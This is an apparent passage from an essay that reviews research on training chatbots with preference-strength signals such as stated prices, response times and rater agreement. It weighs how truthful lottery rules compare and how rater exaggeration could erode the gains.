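The theorem doesn't establish how often choices alone lead to the wrong model, but conflicts between requests occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons while training a model on plain choices, and the model got worse on 27% of them even as it improved overall.

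### Stated prices

The more than 25,000 prices came from five raters, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers who earned about $15 an hour. Some prices were values relative to a reference improvement worth 1, rather than amounts of money. Giving prices took little extra time. Raters agreed about 67% of the time on a small set that several of them judged.

A model trained on the prices predicted new prices with a 55.92% lower squared error than one trained on choices alone. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the prices contain information, but some of the improvement could come from learning the typical size of a price. Suppose raters named $0 half the time and $2 the other half, regardless of the answers. A model trained on these prices would learn to predict $1 every time, with an average squared error of 1. A model trained on choices might predict $2 every time,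 with an average squared error of 2. The first error is 50% lower, although these prices contain no information about which improvements matter. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the prices to match the spread that Bradley-Terry implies, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out. Retraining on shuffled prices would be a better check.

### Training on prices

Whitfill and Slocum's training experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely the chatbot is to give it than when training began. Their cardinal version trains the chatbot to make the gap between two answers' scores equal the stated price.

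In the first experiment, raters compared models that differed on only three requests, few enough for a person to judge each model as a whole. Here, DPO favours the model that wins more requests, and the cardinal version favours the one with the higher total price. Over 401 cases, the cardinal version chose a model the rater liked at least as much as the alternative 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Judging by the percentages, the rater had no preference in 12 of these and preferred the cardinal version's choice in 32 of the other 36.

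This is good evidence that one person's prices add up to that person's overall preference, but it doesn't show that $5 means the same to two different people. Whitfill and Slocum also chose this design after several pilots because it looked promising, so the result may somewhat overstate how well it works.

The second experiment used simulated preferences. A reward model supplied exact strengths for a large set of comparisons, and the researchers used them to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. The cardinal version got 50% more reward than DPO and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO after 14,000. But people don't report exact strengths, so these results are closer to an upper limit on the gain than a forecast of it.

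The third experiment trained the same model on the real prices:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons where the model favoured the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
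| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

(Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, judged importance and separated substance from style.)

The pattern fits the theory. Prices hardly changed how often the model was right, but they shifted its successes towards comparisons that mattered more. The size of the gain is much less certain. The model won 55% more often against GPT-4, which means about two more wins in every hundred. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures, and the results depend heavily on a setting that controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Across three values of that setting, the cardinal version's score on the first measure ranged from 34% to 65%. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods were almost level.

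### Prices that nobody pays

Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that hypothetical payments like these usually differ little from real ones. But in Weaver and Prelec's experiment on donations, people promised far more than they gave. People whose stated prices influenced a model's behavior would have another reason to inflate them.

These raters had little reason to exaggerate, because the method is meant to capture the developer's preference and doesn't have to settle conflicts between raters. They also earned bonuses for agreeing with each other, which gave them a reason to name the price they expected others to name. The experiments therefore show what prices can add when raters apply someone else's standards, but not what they can add when raters compete over the result.

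Dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do, would limit some exaggeration. If prices count as positive for one answer and negative for the other, and sum to roughly zero, the division fixes the sum of their squares, as a budget of credits does under quadratic voting. A rater then gains nothing by multiplying every price by ten, but can still inflate a few. Suppose a rater has 100 comparisons worth $1 each and claims that one is worth $10. After the division, that price counts as 7.1 and each of the others as 0.71.

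### Inferring strength from behaviour

ResponseRank, developed by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses signals such as response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Some raters are quicker than others, so the method compares times only within a group, such as the answers of one rater. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones.

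For a group of two, let s₁ be the score gap on the faster comparison and s₂ the gap on the slower one, each measured in favour of the chosen answer. Training tries to make this probability as large as possible:

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1).

The 1s represent an artificial comparison that has a gap of zero and is always ranked last. A gap of 2 on the faster comparison and 1 on the slower one gives a probability of 49%, but swapping them gives 22%, so training favours a larger gap on the faster comparison. With one comparison in the group, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

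In simulations where response times reflected preference strength, ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry to reach the same performance. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the times, the results got worse, so the improvement came from the information in the times.

They then tested three signals on MultiPref, which has ratings from 227 people and four ratings for each pair of answers. They measured how well the resulting reward models did on RewardBench 2, a standard test:

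- Response time was not a useful signal. The raters also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, which may have hidden any link between speed and strength.
- Stated strength (slight or clear) raised the score by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, which could easily be chance.
- Agreement among the four raters raised the score by 3.0 points, and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons.

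The best signal was therefore agreement among raters, which does not measure intensity. Agreement may have helped mainly by identifying the clearer judgments, which is useful for questions of quality but can be harmful when people's interests conflict. In the gossiping chatbot example, 99 raters out of 100 mildly enjoy the gossip, so a method based on agreement would treat this as one of the strongest preferences in the dataset.

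Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test raters who knew about the signals. Response time would be easy to manipulate, because raters could make a preference count for more by clicking sooner. Ranking each rater's response times limits this, because hurrying on every comparison leaves the ranking unchanged. A manipulator has to hurry on some comparisons and delay on others, much as a quota forces raters to save their top grades. But delaying only requires waiting, and raters who hurry may stop reading properly.

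Agreement is harder for one person to fake because it depends on three other people, but a group could still fake it by coordinating its votes. Even a single rater could vote against a preference they barely care about, which would lower that comparison in the ranking and raise the ones they care about more.

### What a truthful lottery would cost

Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices to estimate how much total benefit is lost under a truthful rule. They inferred each person's preferences from their own choices, then compared two models. One always picks the option with the highest total benefit. The other reproduces a random dictatorship, a strategyproof rule that gives everyone an equal chance of deciding.

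| Dataset | What people chose between | Benefit lost by the lottery | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | Chatbot answers (2,387 raters) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food (19 people) | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 41.8% | 0.41 |

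Benefit here means improvement over a coin toss, so on Community Alignment the lottery achieves 74% of the improvement that the best model would. The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on each side, so a margin of 0.60 means an 80 to 20 split.

Losses are larger where people are more evenly divided, and some of the loss comes from using a lottery rather than from ignoring how strongly people feel. Suppose ten people care equally about a question, and eight of them prefer A. The best model always chooses A, but the lottery chooses it only 80% of the time and loses 40% of the possible improvement. A majority vote also ignores how strongly people feel, but it would lose nothing here because it would always choose A.

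If everyone cared equally and every question had the average margin, the lottery would lose 34%, 40%, 48% and 59% on the four datasets. The actual losses are all smaller, partly because questions with lopsided votes can contribute more to the total benefit. So we can't tell from the table how much of the loss comes from ignoring how strongly people care. Majority voting on each question is also strategyproof in this model and might lose much less, but Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't include it in the comparison. It would do worse than the lottery on questions where a minority cares enough to outweigh the majority.

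### Disagreement about direction and strength

Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the limited losses partly to how people in the data disagree. In the kidney and food datasets, most people want the same features, such as more years of life from a transplant, but weigh them differently. In the other two datasets, people often want opposite things. This explanation is incomplete, since the lottery loses more on food donation than on chatbot answers.

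One reason is that people with the same goals can make opposite choices if they weight those goals differently. Suppose two people both want donations to reach poor neighbourhoods and to travel short distances. One gives poverty a weight of 2 and distance a weight of 1, and the other does the reverse. If one recipient is poorer and the other is closer by the same amount, the two people choose different recipients. The lottery depends on whether people choose the same option, so the losses follow the majority margin more closely than they follow agreement about features.

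In the worst case that Wojtowicz and colleagues construct, the lottery's losses have no limit. One person strongly wants something that everyone else mildly opposes, and the two sides cancel out exactly. Everyone also shares another, much weaker wish. The best model would serve that wish, but the lottery barely does, because each person's ideal model is shaped almost entirely by the dispute. However, even the best model would be only a small improvement.

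The gossip example shows that the absolute harm can be large too. The lottery in that example repeats the gossip 99% of the time. Compared with a coin toss, it does almost as much harm as the best model does good, which is a loss of 198% on the table's scale.

The four datasets contain nothing so extreme, but they may not be a fair test. The participants mostly judged what should happen to other people, and nobody asked the kidney patients how much they stood to lose. The preference strengths are also estimated from how consistently people chose, so someone who answers carefully can appear to feel strongly.

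The estimates are weakest for Moral Machine. They correctly predicted 60% of new choices in a sample of 200 people, compared with 88% for kidney allocation, and their probabilities were less accurate than always guessing 50%. Errors like these make people look more divided than they are, so the 41.8% loss is probably an overestimate.

A developer who already trains on plain choices may lose nothing by switching to the lottery. Under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues' result on plain choices, the two methods give the same result if raters are perfectly consistent. In that case, the percentages in the table are the most the developer could gain by learning the true strength of everyone's preferences. Dishonest reports of strength could erase that gain or leave people worse off than before.

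### How many exaggerators would it take?

No one seems to have published a simulation that trains a chatbot on intensity ratings when a known share of raters exaggerate, and measures how the chatbot changes. But simple arithmetic shows how quickly exaggeration could erase the advantage of using intensity ratings.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A with a strength of 1, and 40% prefer B with a strength of 2, on a scale that ends at 3, so B has the higher total benefit. Now suppose the same share of raters on each side report 3 instead. The table shows A's lead in the reward model under two of the losses from earlier sections.

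| Share who report 3 | Squared error | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| 10% | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

B loses its lead when a quarter of raters exaggerate, and above that share the winner is the same as in a plain vote. If only A's supporters exaggerate, B loses its lead when a sixth of them do, or 10% of all raters. The threshold would be higher if B had a larger lead when everyone rated honestly. For comparison, about a quarter of the Milan students' choices were at the predicted end of the scale before they saw any results.

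Sun and colleagues came closest to a training simulation when they tested what happens if one of two groups overstates its size. Their training method multiplies each group's rewards by its size, so claiming twice as many members has the same effect as every member doubling the strength of their preferences. The more a group overstated its size, the more it benefited from the resulting model, whether it really made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the members. But the whole group always exaggerated together, the other group stayed honest, and the test used blended models instead of full training runs.

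Kleine Buening and colleagues mention related research on training when an attacker has reversed some of the comparisons. It tests resistance to sabotage, whereas a rater who exaggerates chooses the right answer and misstates only the strength of the preference.

A direct simulation would be practical. Each of Whitfill and Slocum's training runs took about five hours on one graphics processor, so testing ten shares of exaggerators three times each would take about 150 hours. The researchers would need a dataset with many raters who disagree, so they could use the five-rater price data only if they invented opposing preferences. They could inflate the ratings of a chosen group, train a model on the result, and score its answers using the original ratings. They should also train a model on plain choices from the same raters, to find how much exaggeration makes strength ratings worse than having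 none.
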